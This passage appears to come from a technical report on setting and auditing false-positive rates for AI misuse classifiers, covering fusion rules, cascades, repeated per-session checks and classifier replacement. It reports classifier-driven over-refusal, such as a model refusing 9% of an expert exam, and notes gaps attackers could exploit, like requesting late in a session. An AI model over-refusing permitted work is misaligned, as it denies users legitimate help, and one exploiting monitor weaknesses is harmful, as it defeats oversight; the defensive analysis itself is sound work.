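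The same study describes a way to choose which prompts people should review for novel attacks. For each prompt that received a harmful answer, the method replaces the request with ten other harmful requests in turn and checks whether the model answers those too. If the model does so for at least five kinds of harm, the rest of the prompt is probably a reusable jailbreak. The method caught 51% of the AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the GCG prompts that had produced harmful answers. Its false-positive rate of about 1% is too high for automatic blocking, but a reviewer would find far more missed attacks this way than in a random audit. Attacks found this way can be added to the training data, but they can't replace the random audit as a measure of how much misuse gets past the classifier.

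### Wrong, late and missing labels

Reviewers often disagree about dual-use prompts, which could come from either a researcher or an attacker. Even experts' labels depend on the definition they use. *JailbreaksOverTime* checked 2,674 prompts that another dataset had labelled as jailbreaks and found that only about 35% met its own definition, which required a template that works with any harmful request.

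Reviewer errors can look like a change in the false-positive rate. Suppose reviewers mislabel 10% of flagged prompts in each direction, and the true rate is 0.1%:

| Base rate of misuse | Benign prompts flagged, per million | Misuse prompts flagged, per million | False-positive rate that reviewers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 90 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 900 | 0.10% |
| 1% | 990 | 9,000 | 0.18% |

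When misuse becomes common, reviewers wrongly clear so many misuse prompts that the measured false-positive rate nearly doubles. An online update would then raise the threshold, even though there is more misuse to catch.

Even very careful reviewers can be too inaccurate to audit unflagged prompts. If they mislabel one in 1,000 benign prompts as misuse, they will count about 1,000 missed misuse prompts per million, when the true number in the example is ten. A second reviewer should therefore check every prompt labeled as misuse.

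When reviewers disagree about some flags, the provider can report the false-positive rate as a range. If reviewers agree that 800 of the 1,090 flagged prompts are benign and 50 are misuse, the rate lies between 0.08% and 0.104%, depending on how many of the other 240 are benign. Having reviewers relabel the same set of old prompts every few months would show whether their standards have changed.

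Labels also arrive late. Leong notes that production safety systems usually don't get them in real time, so a provider may discover a failure only after days or weeks. A sequential test can still use late labels, though its alarm comes later. An online update, however, can overcorrect. Suppose the false-positive rate triples to 0.3% at a product with 10,000 prompts a day, and the provider applies a week of updates together, with a step of 0.0001. The level falls from 0.001 to −0.013, and the system then flags nothing for about 13 days. When labels are late, calculating a new threshold from the whole batch is safer.

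Some labels take longer than others, which can bias the result. Reviewers can clear a recipe in seconds, while a virology question may wait for an expert. If the provider counts only finished reviews, easy cases will be overrepresented, so it should wait until nearly all of a week's flagged prompts have labels.

Appeals are a biased source of labels because the users who appeal are not a random sample of those flagged. A paying customer whose work has stopped is more likely to appeal than someone who can reword the question, and an automated program may never appeal. Users may not notice a flag if the system only passes their request to a weaker model. If 5% of wrongly flagged users appeal, 1,000 false positives produce 50 appeals. A more visible appeal button could double that number without changing the false-positive rate.

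Inverse-probability weights could correct for this only if the provider knew how likely each kind of user was to appeal, and they can't account for users who never appeal. Appeals can still quickly reveal a new kind of false positive, such as a software update that makes the classifier flag every invoice. To measure how common that error is, the provider has to draw its own random sample of flagged prompts.

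## Rules for combining several classifiers

A provider may run several classifiers on the same prompt, such as a probe and a larger classifier, as Anthropic does, or separate classifiers for cyberattacks and biology. Even if each has a false-positive rate of exactly 0.1%, the system as a whole may flag a different share of benign prompts. Users experience this joint rate, which depends on the fusion rule that turns the separate outputs into one decision and on how often the classifiers wrongly flag the same benign prompts.

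### Any, all, or k of n

The simplest fusion rules count flags. "Any" flags a prompt if at least one classifier does, "all" requires a flag from every classifier, and "k of n" requires at least k flags. If classifier i has a false-positive rate of F_i and the classifiers err independently on benign prompts, the joint rates are

any: 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) … (1 − F_n)

all: F₁ × F₂ × … × F_n

k of n, with equal rates F: Σ C(n, j) F^j (1 − F)^(n−j), summed over j from k to n

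Three classifiers at 0.1% give 0.30% under "any". Two of three at 1% give 0.03%.

Real classifiers rarely err independently. For example, all of them can wrongly flag a nurse's question about overdoses. If a prompt is flagged when any classifier flags it, the combined false-positive rate lies between the highest single rate and the sum of the rates, here between 0.1% and 0.3%, however the errors are correlated. If all classifiers must flag it, the combined rate can't exceed the lowest single rate.

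If n classifiers each have a false-positive rate of F, a rule that flags a prompt when at least k of them flag it has a false-positive rate of at most nF/k. The classifiers together raise an average of nF false flags per benign prompt, and each benign prompt that the rule flags accounts for at least k of them. Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, credit this result to Rüger. If the rule requires two of three classifiers and each has a 1% false-positive rate, the limit is 1.5%, which is higher than any single classifier's rate. The system would reach this limit if A and B both flagged 0.5% of benign prompts, A and C flagged a different 0.5%, and B and C flagged another 0.5% that overlapped with neither.

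Wrongly assuming that the classifiers' false positives are independent does little harm under the "any" rule, because the calculated false-positive rate of 0.30% is already almost the worst case. Under the "two of three" rule, the true rate could be 50 times the calculated one.

*HE-Guardrail* (2026) tested three detectors on the same 1,805 benign prompts, more than half of them from a benchmark designed to provoke false positives. Llama Guard flagged 33 prompts, GradSafe three and JBShield one. An "any" rule, which flags a prompt if at least one detector does, would flag 33 to 37 prompts (1.83% to 2.05%), depending on how much the detectors' false positives overlap. A "two of three" rule would flag at most four (0.22%). On another benign set, *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports false-positive rates of 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation tool, 0.6% for PromptGuard and 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, so an "any"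 rule would give between 2.2% and 2.9%. In both cases, one classifier causes most of the false positives, and raising its threshold would reduce them far more than removing one of the others.

### Splitting a false-positive budget

A provider can guarantee a joint rate of at most 0.1% under "any" by choosing thresholds whose separate rates add up to 0.1%. An equal split among three classifiers gives each 0.03333%. If the provider knew that the classifiers were independent, it could allow each 0.03334%, so the equal split is barely stricter than necessary in that case. The margin is wider when the classifiers flag the same prompts. If all three always agreed, the joint rate would be 0.033%, a third of what is permitted. Lower separate rates also require larger samples. Estimating a rate of 0.033% to within 25% takes 192,000 benign prompts, compared with 64,000 for a rate of 0.1%.

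Splitting the false-positive budget equally among classifiers is rarely best. The provider should divide it so that allowing one more false flag would catch the same amount of extra misuse whichever classifier received it, as with separate groups of prompts. Only misuse that no other classifier catches counts as extra. Suppose a slightly larger budget would let classifier A catch 40 more misuse prompts, 35 of which B already catches, while the same increase would let C catch 15 that the others miss. The increase should go to C, even though A looks better when tested alone.

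### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Counting flags gives a reliable classifier no more influence than an unreliable one. To find the best rule, the provider can list every possible combination x of outputs and calculate its likelihood ratio:

L(x) = probability of x for a misuse prompt / probability of x for a benign prompt

Let L(x) be the probability of a combination of classifier outputs x among misuse prompts, divided by its probability among benign prompts. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a rule that flags the combinations with the highest L(x) catches at least as much misuse as any other rule with the same false-positive rate. Flagging a combination raises the false-positive rate by its probability among benign prompts and the detection rate by its probability among misuse prompts, so L(x) is the gain in detection rate per unit increase in false-positive rate.

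Suppose the rule flags every combination with a ratio above c. A different rule with the same false-positive rate must drop some of these combinations and flag others with ratios of c or less. This lowers the detection rate, because each unit of false-positive rate moved loses more than c in detection and gains at most c. If flagging the last combination would push the false-positive rate over its limit, the system can flag a random share of the prompts that produce it.

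### Chair–Varshney weights

Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, derived the best rule for detectors that report only yes or no. If the detectors err independently, on benign and on misuse prompts alike, the likelihood ratio is a product with one factor per detector, and its logarithm is a sum. For a classifier with detection rate D_i and false-positive rate F_i,

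a flag adds ln(D_i / F_i)

no flag adds ln((1 − D_i) / (1 − F_i)), which is negative for any useful classifier

The system flags the prompt if the total exceeds a threshold. In the original version, this threshold depends on the base rate and on how serious each kind of error is. *Active Authentication on Mobile Devices* (2015), which uses writing style, location and other signals to check who is using a phone, notes that the base rates aren't available in practice and suggests holding the false-alarm rate fixed instead. Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias derived the fixed-rate version using the Neyman–Pearson lemma in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* (1987).

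Take three invented classifiers and a joint target of 0.1%:

| Classifier | FPR | Detection rate | Weight of a flag | Weight of no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | 40% | 8.29 | −0.51 |
| B | 2% | 60% | 3.40 | −0.90 |
| C | 4.5% | 70% | 2.74 | −1.16 |

If they err independently, the eight possible combinations have these totals:

| Flagged by | Total weight | Benign prompts, per million | Misuse prompts, per thousand |
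|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 14.4 | 0.1 | 168 |
| A and B | 10.5 | 2 | 72 |
| A and C | 10.1 | 4 | 112 |
| A only | 6.2 | 94 | 48 |
| B and C | 5.6 | 900 | 252 |
| B only | 1.7 | 19,098 | 108 |
| C only | 1.3 | 44,096 | 168 |
| None | −2.6 | 935,806 | 72 |

With a threshold of 5, the system flags the first five rows, which cover every prompt flagged by A or by both B and C. The joint false-positive rate is 0.1% and the detection rate is 65.2%. A "two of three" rule would detect 60.4% at a false-positive rate of 0.09%, because it does not flag prompts that only A flags. Lowering the threshold to include the next row would raise the false-positive rate to 2.0%, and no threshold gives a rate in between.

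#### Outdated inputs

The weights depend on six rates and the assumption of independence, any of which can become outdated. If a change of topics doubles the false-positive rates of B and C, both flag the same benign prompt four times as often, and the joint false-positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.37%. If a new attack method lowers A's detection rate from 40% to 2%, the joint false-positive rate stays the same but joint detection falls to 43%. A flag from A alone should then count for less than flags from both B and C, but the old weights still rank it higher.

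Dependence between the classifiers can raise the joint false-positive rate even more, without changing any of the six rates. If C also flags half of the benign prompts that B flags, the joint rate is about 1%, ten times the target.

*Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends the Chair–Varshney rule to dependent detectors, but the extension requires correlations of every order. For three classifiers, that means three pairwise correlations and one three-way correlation for benign prompts, and another four for misuse. For ten classifiers, it means 1,013 for each. With only three classifiers, counting how often each of the eight possible combinations of decisions occurs is easier.

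Providers usually know their classifiers' false-positive rates much better than their detection rates. *Decision Fusion with Unknown Sensor Detection Probability* (2013) studies this case and lists counting flags as one fallback. Using a rough guess at the detection rates may work better than counting. Raising a classifier's detection rate from 20% to 80% changes the weight of its flag by only 1.4, while the difference between A's and C's false-positive rates changes it by 6.1.

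*Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* estimates both rates without labels by comparing each detector's decisions with the combined decision of the others. This is risky for classifiers trained on similar data, because when they all make the same mistake, the comparison counts it as correct.

### Joint thresholds in radar networks

Radar engineers have combined fusion rules with thresholds that adjust to local noise. Barkat and Varshney (1987), in *On Adaptive Cell-Averaging CFAR Radar Signal Detection*, analysed a network of radars that use cell averaging and send only yes/no decisions to a fusion centre. They chose all the radars' threshold multipliers together to detect as many targets as possible at a fixed overall false-alarm rate.

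In their example, one radar has four reference cells, the other has six, and the joint target is 0.01%. Under "any", the best multipliers give the smaller radar a false-alarm rate of 0.004% and the larger one 0.006%, so the radar with the better noise estimate gets more of the budget. Under "all", the rates are 2.5% and 0.4%, whose product is 0.01%. Their formulas give these detection rates:

| Average target strength | Larger radar alone | Any | All |
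|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the noise | 18% | 20% | 28% |
| 100 times the noise | 81% | 93% | 86% |

The "all" rule is better for weak targets because each radar can use a much lower threshold. The "any" rule is better for strong targets because one radar can detect an echo that has faded at the other. The two rules perform equally well when the echo is about 28 times the noise. Similarly, "any" should suit attacks that one specialised classifier recognises clearly, and "all" should suit attacks that look mildly suspicious to every classifier.

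But the "all" rule relies heavily on the two radars' false alarms being independent. If they coincided, the combined false-alarm rate could reach 0.4%, 40 times the target. Under the "any" rule, it could not exceed the target of 0.01%.

Barkat and Varshney also let the optimisation choose the fusion rule itself, which they say takes an overwhelming amount of computation. For a target about three times as strong as the noise, the chosen rule did no better than the "all" rule. Their theory, described in *Decentralized CFAR signal detection* (Barkat and Varshney, 1989), also covers "k of n" rules. In every version, each radar keeps its own false-alarm rate constant when the noise level changes, and the joint rate stays constant too because the radars' false alarms are independent. If classifiers share mistakes, their joint rate can change even while each separate rate stays on target.

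### Combining scores instead of decisions

A yes/no output doesn't show how far the score was from the threshold. Thomopoulos and colleagues calculated what this costs for four independent detectors, each with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 95%:

| What the detectors report | Joint false-alarm rate | Joint detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1.4% | 99.95% |
| Yes or no, and whether the measurement was close to the threshold | 0.13% | 99.98% |
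| The full measurement | 0.1% | 99.98% |

A single extra bit recovers nearly all of the loss. There is also a proof that combining two equally good, independent yes/no detectors can't beat using one of them alone at the same false-alarm rate, but combining three can. *A New Distributed Constant False Alarm Rate Detector* (Amirmehrabi and Viswanathan, 1997) describes a radar network that performs considerably better than the "any" or "all" rule and almost as well as a single detector with access to all the data.

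#### Averages and learned combiners

A classifier's logit is ln(s/(1 − s)), where s is its score. If every score were a correct probability of misuse, each logit would equal the logarithm of that classifier's likelihood ratio plus a constant. For independent classifiers, adding or averaging the logits would then give the optimal ranking of prompts under the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

Classifier scores are often overconfident, so one extreme score can dominate the average of the logits. A score of 0.0001 has a logit of −9.2, which outweighs three scores of 0.95 with logits of 2.9 each. Averaging also counts the same evidence twice when two classifiers are nearly identical.

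A learned combiner, such as a logistic regression on the logits, can correct for both problems by giving overconfident or redundant classifiers less weight. However, it needs labelled misuse prompts as well as benign ones, and its weights can become outdated when attacks change.

Neither method keeps the false-positive rate stable at a fixed threshold when the kinds of prompts change. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) averaged the probabilities from three small jailbreak detectors and set one threshold, 0.65, on the result. The false-positive rate was 10% on the company's own 50-item test and 53% on 200 prompts from a public benchmark. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 53% was measured at 0.65 or at a later threshold of 0.80, but the rate at 0.65 must have been at least that high. Both tests are small, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

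#### Multiplying p-values

Converting each score to a conformal p-value puts all the classifiers on the same scale without requiring correct probabilities. Fisher's method then multiplies the p-values. If they are independent,

−2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_n)

follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom for benign prompts. With three classifiers and a target of 0.1%, the method flags a prompt when the geometric mean of its p-values is at most 2.37%. Three mildly unusual scores are therefore enough. But if the three p-values were always identical, the system would flag 2.37% of benign prompts, almost 24 times the target.

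Brown's correction uses benign prompts to estimate how strongly the terms of Fisher's sum vary together, then adjusts the threshold. Berlin cites earlier work that combined detectors of unusual inputs this way. The correction is exact when the p-values are independent or identical, but Vovk and Wang point out that such extensions of Fisher's method are only approximate.

Brown's correction can fail badly when the target false-positive rate is low, because the correlation it estimates mostly reflects ordinary scores. Suppose the same 1% of benign prompts get the highest scores from all three classifiers, but the classifiers rank prompts independently within this 1% and among the rest. The correlation between two classifiers' log p-values is then only 0.21. With a target of 0.1%, the system would flag all of these prompts, and its false-positive rate would be 1%.

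#### What a guarantee costs

Some combinations keep the false-positive rate at or below its target however the p-values depend on one another, if their thresholds are low enough. The arithmetic mean of valid p-values becomes a valid p-value when multiplied by 2, an old result that Vovk and Wang credit to Rüschendorf. The geometric mean must be multiplied by e (about 2.72), a result they credit to Mattner, though slightly less than e is enough for three p-values. The harmonic mean of three p-values must be multiplied by about 2.75. The minimum of n p-values must be multiplied by n, which is equivalent to the "any" rule with the false-positive budget split equally among the classifiers.

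Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence*, compare these safe thresholds with the ones that would be correct for independent or identical p-values. For three classifiers and a target of 0.1%, the formulas give the thresholds below. The last column shows roughly how much misuse the safe threshold catches if the classifiers are in fact independent, their scores follow bell curves, and each alone would catch 50% at the same target:

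| Combination | Threshold if independent | Threshold if identical | Safe threshold | Detection at the safe threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.033% | 0.1% | 0.033% | 76% |
| Harmonic mean | about 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.036% | 66% |
| Geometric mean (Fisher) | 2.37% | 0.1% | 0.040% | 38% |
| Arithmetic mean | 6.06% | 0.1% | 0.050% | 13% |

With the threshold for independent p-values, Fisher's method would catch about 98% of misuse in this example. A threshold that holds under every kind of dependence lowers this to 38%, which is worse than one classifier alone. The arithmetic mean does even worse, because one high p-value keeps the average high. The minimum loses nothing under independence and needs only one classifier to detect the misuse.

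Chen and colleagues also identify two methods whose thresholds are the same whether the p-values are independent or identical. With three classifiers and a target of 0.1%, the Simes method flags a prompt if its lowest p-value is at most 0.033%, its second lowest at most 0.067%, or its highest at most 0.1%. This keeps the false-positive rate within the target under many kinds of positive dependence, but guaranteeing it under every kind of dependence requires dividing these limits by 1.83. The Cauchy method averages transformed p-values and, under mild conditions, becomes accurate as the target approaches zero.

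A provider can use a less conservative rule when the p-values are exchangeable, as they might be when one language model judges the same prompt several times. According to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), the provider can then take the first p-value, the average of the first two, the average of the first three and so on, and double the lowest. Another version replaces the factor of 2 with a random number between 1 and 2. This catches more misuse, but some decisions depend on the random draw, as with random tie-breaking.

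### One threshold on the fused score

If every classifier has scored the same benign sample, a provider can set a threshold for the combined score without assuming independence or relying on a worst-case guarantee. It can choose any fused score, such as the average logit, Fisher's product or the output of a learned combiner, and calculate it for every prompt in the sample. The threshold is then the score that 0.1% of these prompts exceed, as it would be for a single classifier. Berlin's calibration method would also work, because it needs only benign scores, regardless of how a system produced them.

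This controls the joint rate because the sample includes prompts on which several classifiers err together, in about the same proportion as in traffic. Calibrating each classifier separately measures how often each one errs but not how often their errors coincide, so it can't control the joint rate.

The same approach works for the "any" rule. The provider lowers all the thresholds together until the classifiers collectively flag the allowed 0.1% of the benign sample. Each classifier's own rate is then between 0.033% and 0.1%, depending on how much their false positives overlap. In the bell-curve example, the provider could use Fisher's product with a measured threshold and catch about 98% of misuse if the classifiers were independent. If they were not, the measured threshold would be stricter and detection would be lower, but the false-positive rate would still be on target.

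The final sample should not include prompts that the provider used to train the combiner or to convert scores to p-values. It can be the same size as for a single classifier, however many classifiers contribute to the fused score. The provider also has to repeat the calibration whenever it retrains one of the classifiers. A new version can have the same false-positive rate as the old one but wrongly flag different prompts, which changes how often its mistakes coincide with those of the other classifiers.

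## Cascades, repeated checks and shifts in joint errors

A threshold set on the fused score keeps the joint false-positive rate at its target only while the classifiers' mistakes overlap as often as they did in the calibration sample. A new topic in user prompts can change that overlap without changing any individual classifier's false-positive rate.

### When classifiers start to make the same mistakes

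Suppose two classifiers each have a false-positive rate of 3%, and the system flags a prompt only if both do. If they err independently, the joint rate is 3% × 3%, or 0.09%. If they always err on the same prompts, it is 3%, which is 33 times as high. For two classifiers with the same rate F, and a correlation ρ between their false flags,

joint rate under "all" = F² + ρF(1 − F)

A correlation of only 0.1 therefore raises the joint rate to 0.38%.

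This can happen even if the provider maintains both thresholds. Suppose a new kind of security question grows to 2% of benign traffic, and both classifiers flag every example. Each classifier's false-positive rate rises to about 5%, so the provider raises both thresholds until each rate is back at 3%. If the new questions score high enough that both classifiers still flag them all, the 3% of benign traffic that each classifier flags now consists of the 2% from the new topic and about 1% from everything else. Both classifiers are on target, but the joint rate is about 2%, or 22 times what it was.

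Under the "any" rule, the same change lowers the joint rate from 5.9% to 4.0%, because two false flags on one prompt interrupt only one person. The joint rate cannot exceed 6% while each classifier's rate stays at 3%. A rise in one classifier's rate adds more false positives under "any" than under "all". If one rate triples to 9% and the errors stay independent, the joint rate rises to 11.7% under "any" but only to 0.27% under "all".

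Fable 5 uses a form of the "any" rule. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* says that a request goes to a weaker model if the classifiers detect cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (copying a model's abilities to train a competitor). *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused 9% of Humanity's Last Exam, a test with expert questions from many fields. This may be because one classifier reacting to one subject is enough to trigger the rule.

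Topics can also make errors dependent when the classifiers err independently within each topic. Kramár and colleagues tested their preferred probe and a prompted language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on ordinary coding prompts and on harmless security questions that resemble attacks:

| Benign prompts | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Both, if independent within the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.002% |
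| Security | 6.71% | 14.09% | 0.95% |

If security questions made up 5% of benign traffic and coding the rest, each classifier would have an overall false-positive rate of about 1%. Multiplying those rates gives 0.01%, but both classifiers would wrongly flag 0.049% of benign traffic, nearly all of it security questions. If their mistakes on security questions overlapped as much as possible, this joint rate would be about 0.34%. The false-positive rates for security questions are rough because they come from a test set of only about 150 prompts.

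### What a topic shift does to a cascade

In a cascade, a cheap classifier reads every prompt and escalates the suspicious ones to a costlier classifier. If the second classifier alone makes the final decision, the system flags only prompts that both would flag, so a cascade is the "all" rule run in sequence. Its joint rate is

joint FPR = escalation rate on benign prompts × second stage's FPR on the escalated ones

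This holds whether or not the errors are independent, but the second factor is the second stage's false-positive rate on escalated prompts, which can differ from the rate a developer would measure on ordinary prompts. Leong found that OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrongly flagged 0.7% of 1,000 benign prompts. Behind a first stage that escalates 5% of benign prompts, the model would give a joint rate of 0.035% only if the escalated prompts were no harder than the rest. If all its mistakes were among the escalated prompts, the joint rate would be 0.7%.

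Take an invented cascade whose first stage escalates 4% of general prompts and 50% of biology prompts. The second stage then flags 0.5% of the escalated general prompts and 3% of the escalated biology prompts. When biology grows from 2% to 10% of benign traffic, both factors rise:

| Biology's share of benign traffic | Escalated | Second stage's FPR on those | Joint FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.9% | 1.0% | 0.050% |
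| 10% | 8.6% | 2.0% | 0.168% |

The second factor doubles, even though the second classifier behaves as before on each kind of prompt, because biology prompts have risen from 20% to 58% of the prompts that reach it.

The second stage also has 75% more work. How much this adds to total compute depends on how much the first stage uses. In an earlier cascade that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated roughly 10% of traffic. The first stage accounted for 77% of total compute, so a 75% rise in escalations would have added only about 17% to the total. With a first-stage probe that uses almost no compute, the same rise would increase the total by nearly 75%, though from a much lower starting point.

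If the second stage can check only 6% of traffic and the first stage escalates more than that, the provider must delay answers, leave some suspicious prompts unchecked or raise the escalation threshold. Raising the threshold to keep the load constant is as vulnerable to floods of borderline prompts as using a sliding window.

Kramár and colleagues give their cascade a second threshold, above which the probe flags a prompt without consulting the language model:

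joint FPR = share of benign prompts above the upper threshold + share between the thresholds × language model's FPR on those

When the cascade sent only about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, its weighted error was lower than that of either classifier alone, though the uncertainty was large. But the cascade flags prompts above the upper threshold without sending them to the language model. If a new topic pushes 1% of benign prompts above that threshold, the cascade's false-positive rate is at least 1%, however accurate the language model is.

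The second stage can also fail if its output limit is too low. Leong tested monitors that reason before giving a score and found that under a tight limit they returned nothing, so the software recorded a default score. With OpenAI's o3, half of the benign prompts received a valid score at a limit of 46 tokens, but it took a limit of 117 for half of the adversarial prompts to receive one. If the default means "harmless", a limit between those values lets many attacks through without a visible error. If it means "harmful", every empty reply to a benign prompt becomes a false positive, and the joint rate could approach the full escalation rate.

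### Anthropic's production cascade

The system that Cunningham and colleagues published in January 2026 combines a cascade with a fused score. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes its answer. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange (the prompt and the answer so far) to a second classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average:

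final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

An error in the probe's score therefore affects both factors of the joint rate. If a new topic raises the probe's logits by 2, more benign exchanges reach the second stage, and their final logits are 1.1 higher. The second classifier's false-positive rate is no longer an upper bound on the joint rate, because a high probe score can outweigh a low score from the classifier.

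The researchers combined the probe with the Haiku-based classifier because the two gave scores that agreed less than those of two external classifiers. They measured agreement by rank correlation on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers tried to extract harmful information. Averaging the probe and the Haiku-based classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging two external classifiers, and used less compute. These results come from attacks, so they don't show that the probe and the classifier make separate mistakes on benign prompts. The researchers also note that the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often.

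Anthropic ran the system in a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, which usually means scoring live traffic without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so about one in 110 escalated exchanges was flagged.

The paper also gives production figures for three earlier systems:

| System | Calibration on WildChat | Flag rate in production |
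|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 0.1% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.1% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 0.1% for the second stage alone | 0.036% |
| Probe with second classifier | not stated | 0.050% |

Two systems with the same target on the same public dataset thus had live rates that differed almost twofold. Both rates were below the target, whereas thresholds set on Dolly mostly gave rates above it on real users' prompts. The paper doesn't explain either difference. The first system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the second Claude Opus 4, and the rates come from the first week after each deployment, according to an appendix. The users and their topics may therefore have differed as much as the classifiers did.

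These are flag rates, not audited false-positive rates, because the paper reports no labels for the flagged queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, nevertheless calls 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries" and describes it as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But the 0.38%, from Sharma and colleagues, is a share of conversations, while the 0.05% is a share of queries. The drop is about 32% when measured from the 0.073% that the newer paper reports for its own version of the original design.

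### Many checks in one session

Anthropic's exchange classifiers check an answer repeatedly as the model writes it, and one flag blocks the rest. Each check is another chance for a false positive. If a benign check raises a false alarm with probability f and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in m checks is

1 − (1 − f)^m

which is close to m × f when that product is small. With one false alarm per 100,000 checks, the same classifier has very different rates depending on what the provider counts:

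| Unit | Checks | Chance of at least one false flag |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 1 | 0.001% |
| One answer | 50 | 0.05% |
| One long agent session | 2,000 | 2.0% |
| One user with 20 such sessions | 40,000 | 33% |

To keep the 2,000-check session at 0.05%, the provider would need a false-alarm rate of one in four million per check.

Real checks are not independent, because consecutive ones cover nearly the same text. If false alarms came in runs of 20 consecutive checks, an average rate of one in 100,000 per check would produce a false alarm in only about 0.1% of the long sessions. If all the checks in a session always gave the same result, the session rate would be 0.001%. The rate per check therefore doesn't determine the rate per session, even when the provider knows how many checks a session contains.

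A very long prompt has a similar effect if the classifier's score depends on the worst few words. Kramár and colleagues took harmless coding requests and added whole codebases, which brought the prompts to more than 900,000 tokens on average. The outcome depended on how each probe combined its scores for individual tokens:

| How the probe combines token scores | FPR, short coding prompts | FPR, very long prompts | Attacks missed in very long prompts |
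|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Highest moving average over a few tokens | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| Sum of 20 separate maxima | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |

The probe that used maxima flagged a long prompt as often as it would flag at least one of about 150 independent short prompts. Averaging over the whole prompt removed the extra false positives but missed almost every attack surrounded by harmless code. The last probe, which the researchers preferred, largely avoided both problems. It also weighted the tokens within each window differently, so window length can't explain the whole improvement.

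Smoothing works because benign text tends to produce isolated spikes, while harmful text scores high for longer. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on the average logit of 16 consecutive tokens. If 15 tokens have logits of −4 and one jumps to 8, the average is −3.25, which still indicates harmless text. In live use, they replace this average with an exponential moving average, which needs only one stored number between tokens. With the flag rate on WildChat held at 0.1%, a window of about 16 tokens stopped the most attacks, and much shorter and much longer windows did worse. Smoothing doesn't help when a benign text, such as a toxicology manual, scores high from beginning to end.

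#### Calibrating on whole sessions

A provider can avoid modelling the correlation between checks by taking the highest score from each benign session and setting the threshold from the sorted list of these maxima. *E-valuator* (2025) does this for systems that monitor AI agents for signs of failure. It calibrates only on successful runs and chooses the threshold with a binomial rule like that of Tong and colleagues. With a chosen confidence, this limits the share of successful runs in which the monitor ever raises an alarm, even though the runs differ in length.

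*ConfGuard* (2026) compares the two approaches for language-model agents that plan machine maintenance. With thresholds calibrated on single time windows, its monitor made the agents abstain wrongly more often than the target allowed. Calibrating on whole machine histories brought the rate below the target on both engine datasets. The method needed 19 histories, but a third dataset had only two, so the guarantee didn't apply to it.

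When a misuse classifier has a target false-positive rate of 0.1% per session, measuring that rate with a relative error of ±25% takes the usual 64,000 benign examples. Each example has to be a whole session, however many checks it contains.

The threshold also depends on the mix of session lengths. At one independent false alarm per 100,000 checks, a service with 99% short answers and 1% long agent sessions from the table would wrongly flag about 0.07% of sessions. If agent sessions grew to 20%, the rate would be 0.44%, six times as high, with no change in topics or the rate per check. Separate thresholds for short and long sessions would correct for this, but the provider doesn't know at the first check how long a session will last. It could instead set one threshold for its chat service and another for its coding agent. A threshold that rose during each session would also limit total false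 alarms, but attackers could wait until late in a session to make their request.

#### Naming the unit

Under 5% of Fable 5 sessions are flagged. If each session had 20 queries and flags were independent, less than about 0.26% of queries would be flagged. If flags clustered in a few sessions, the share of flagged queries could be much higher.

Rates counted in different units can diverge further depending on what happens after a flag. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, written for GPT-5.3-Codex, describes monitors that send suspicious traffic to a less capable model, and a verification programme that affected users can join to regain access. OpenAI planned to replace these account-level checks with request-level ones in most cases. If one false flag diverts all of an account's later requests, the share of requests diverted can be many times the share that the classifier flagged. Anyone publishing a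 rate should therefore state whether it counts checks, answers, sessions or users, and over what period.

### Replacing one classifier

Replacing a classifier can move the fused score's false-positive rate far from its target, even if the new classifier has the same score distribution on benign prompts as the old one. Suppose benign logits from the probe and the classifier follow bell curves with equal spread, and the provider combines them with Anthropic's weights. If their correlation is 0.2, the fused score has 78% of the spread of either one, and the provider sets the threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A new classifier whose correlation with the probe is 0.6 increases that spread to 90%, which raises the false-positive rate at the old threshold to 0.37%. If the correlation instead fell from 0.6 to 0.2, the rate would drop from 0.1% to about 0.02%, and the system would miss misuse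 that it could have caught without exceeding the 0.1% target.

Fixed score levels across releases, as in Berlin's method, would not prevent this, because they hold each classifier's own false-positive rate constant but let the correlation between the classifiers' errors change.

Anthropic has changed individual classifiers in Fable 5's system at least twice. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new cybersecurity classifier that blocked a reported bypass in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. In August, the retrained biology classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Neither figure measures the change in the joint rate. If the biology classifier had caused half of all fallbacks and no other classifier flagged the same requests, the total would have fallen by about 43%. More overlap between the classifiers would have made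 the fall smaller.

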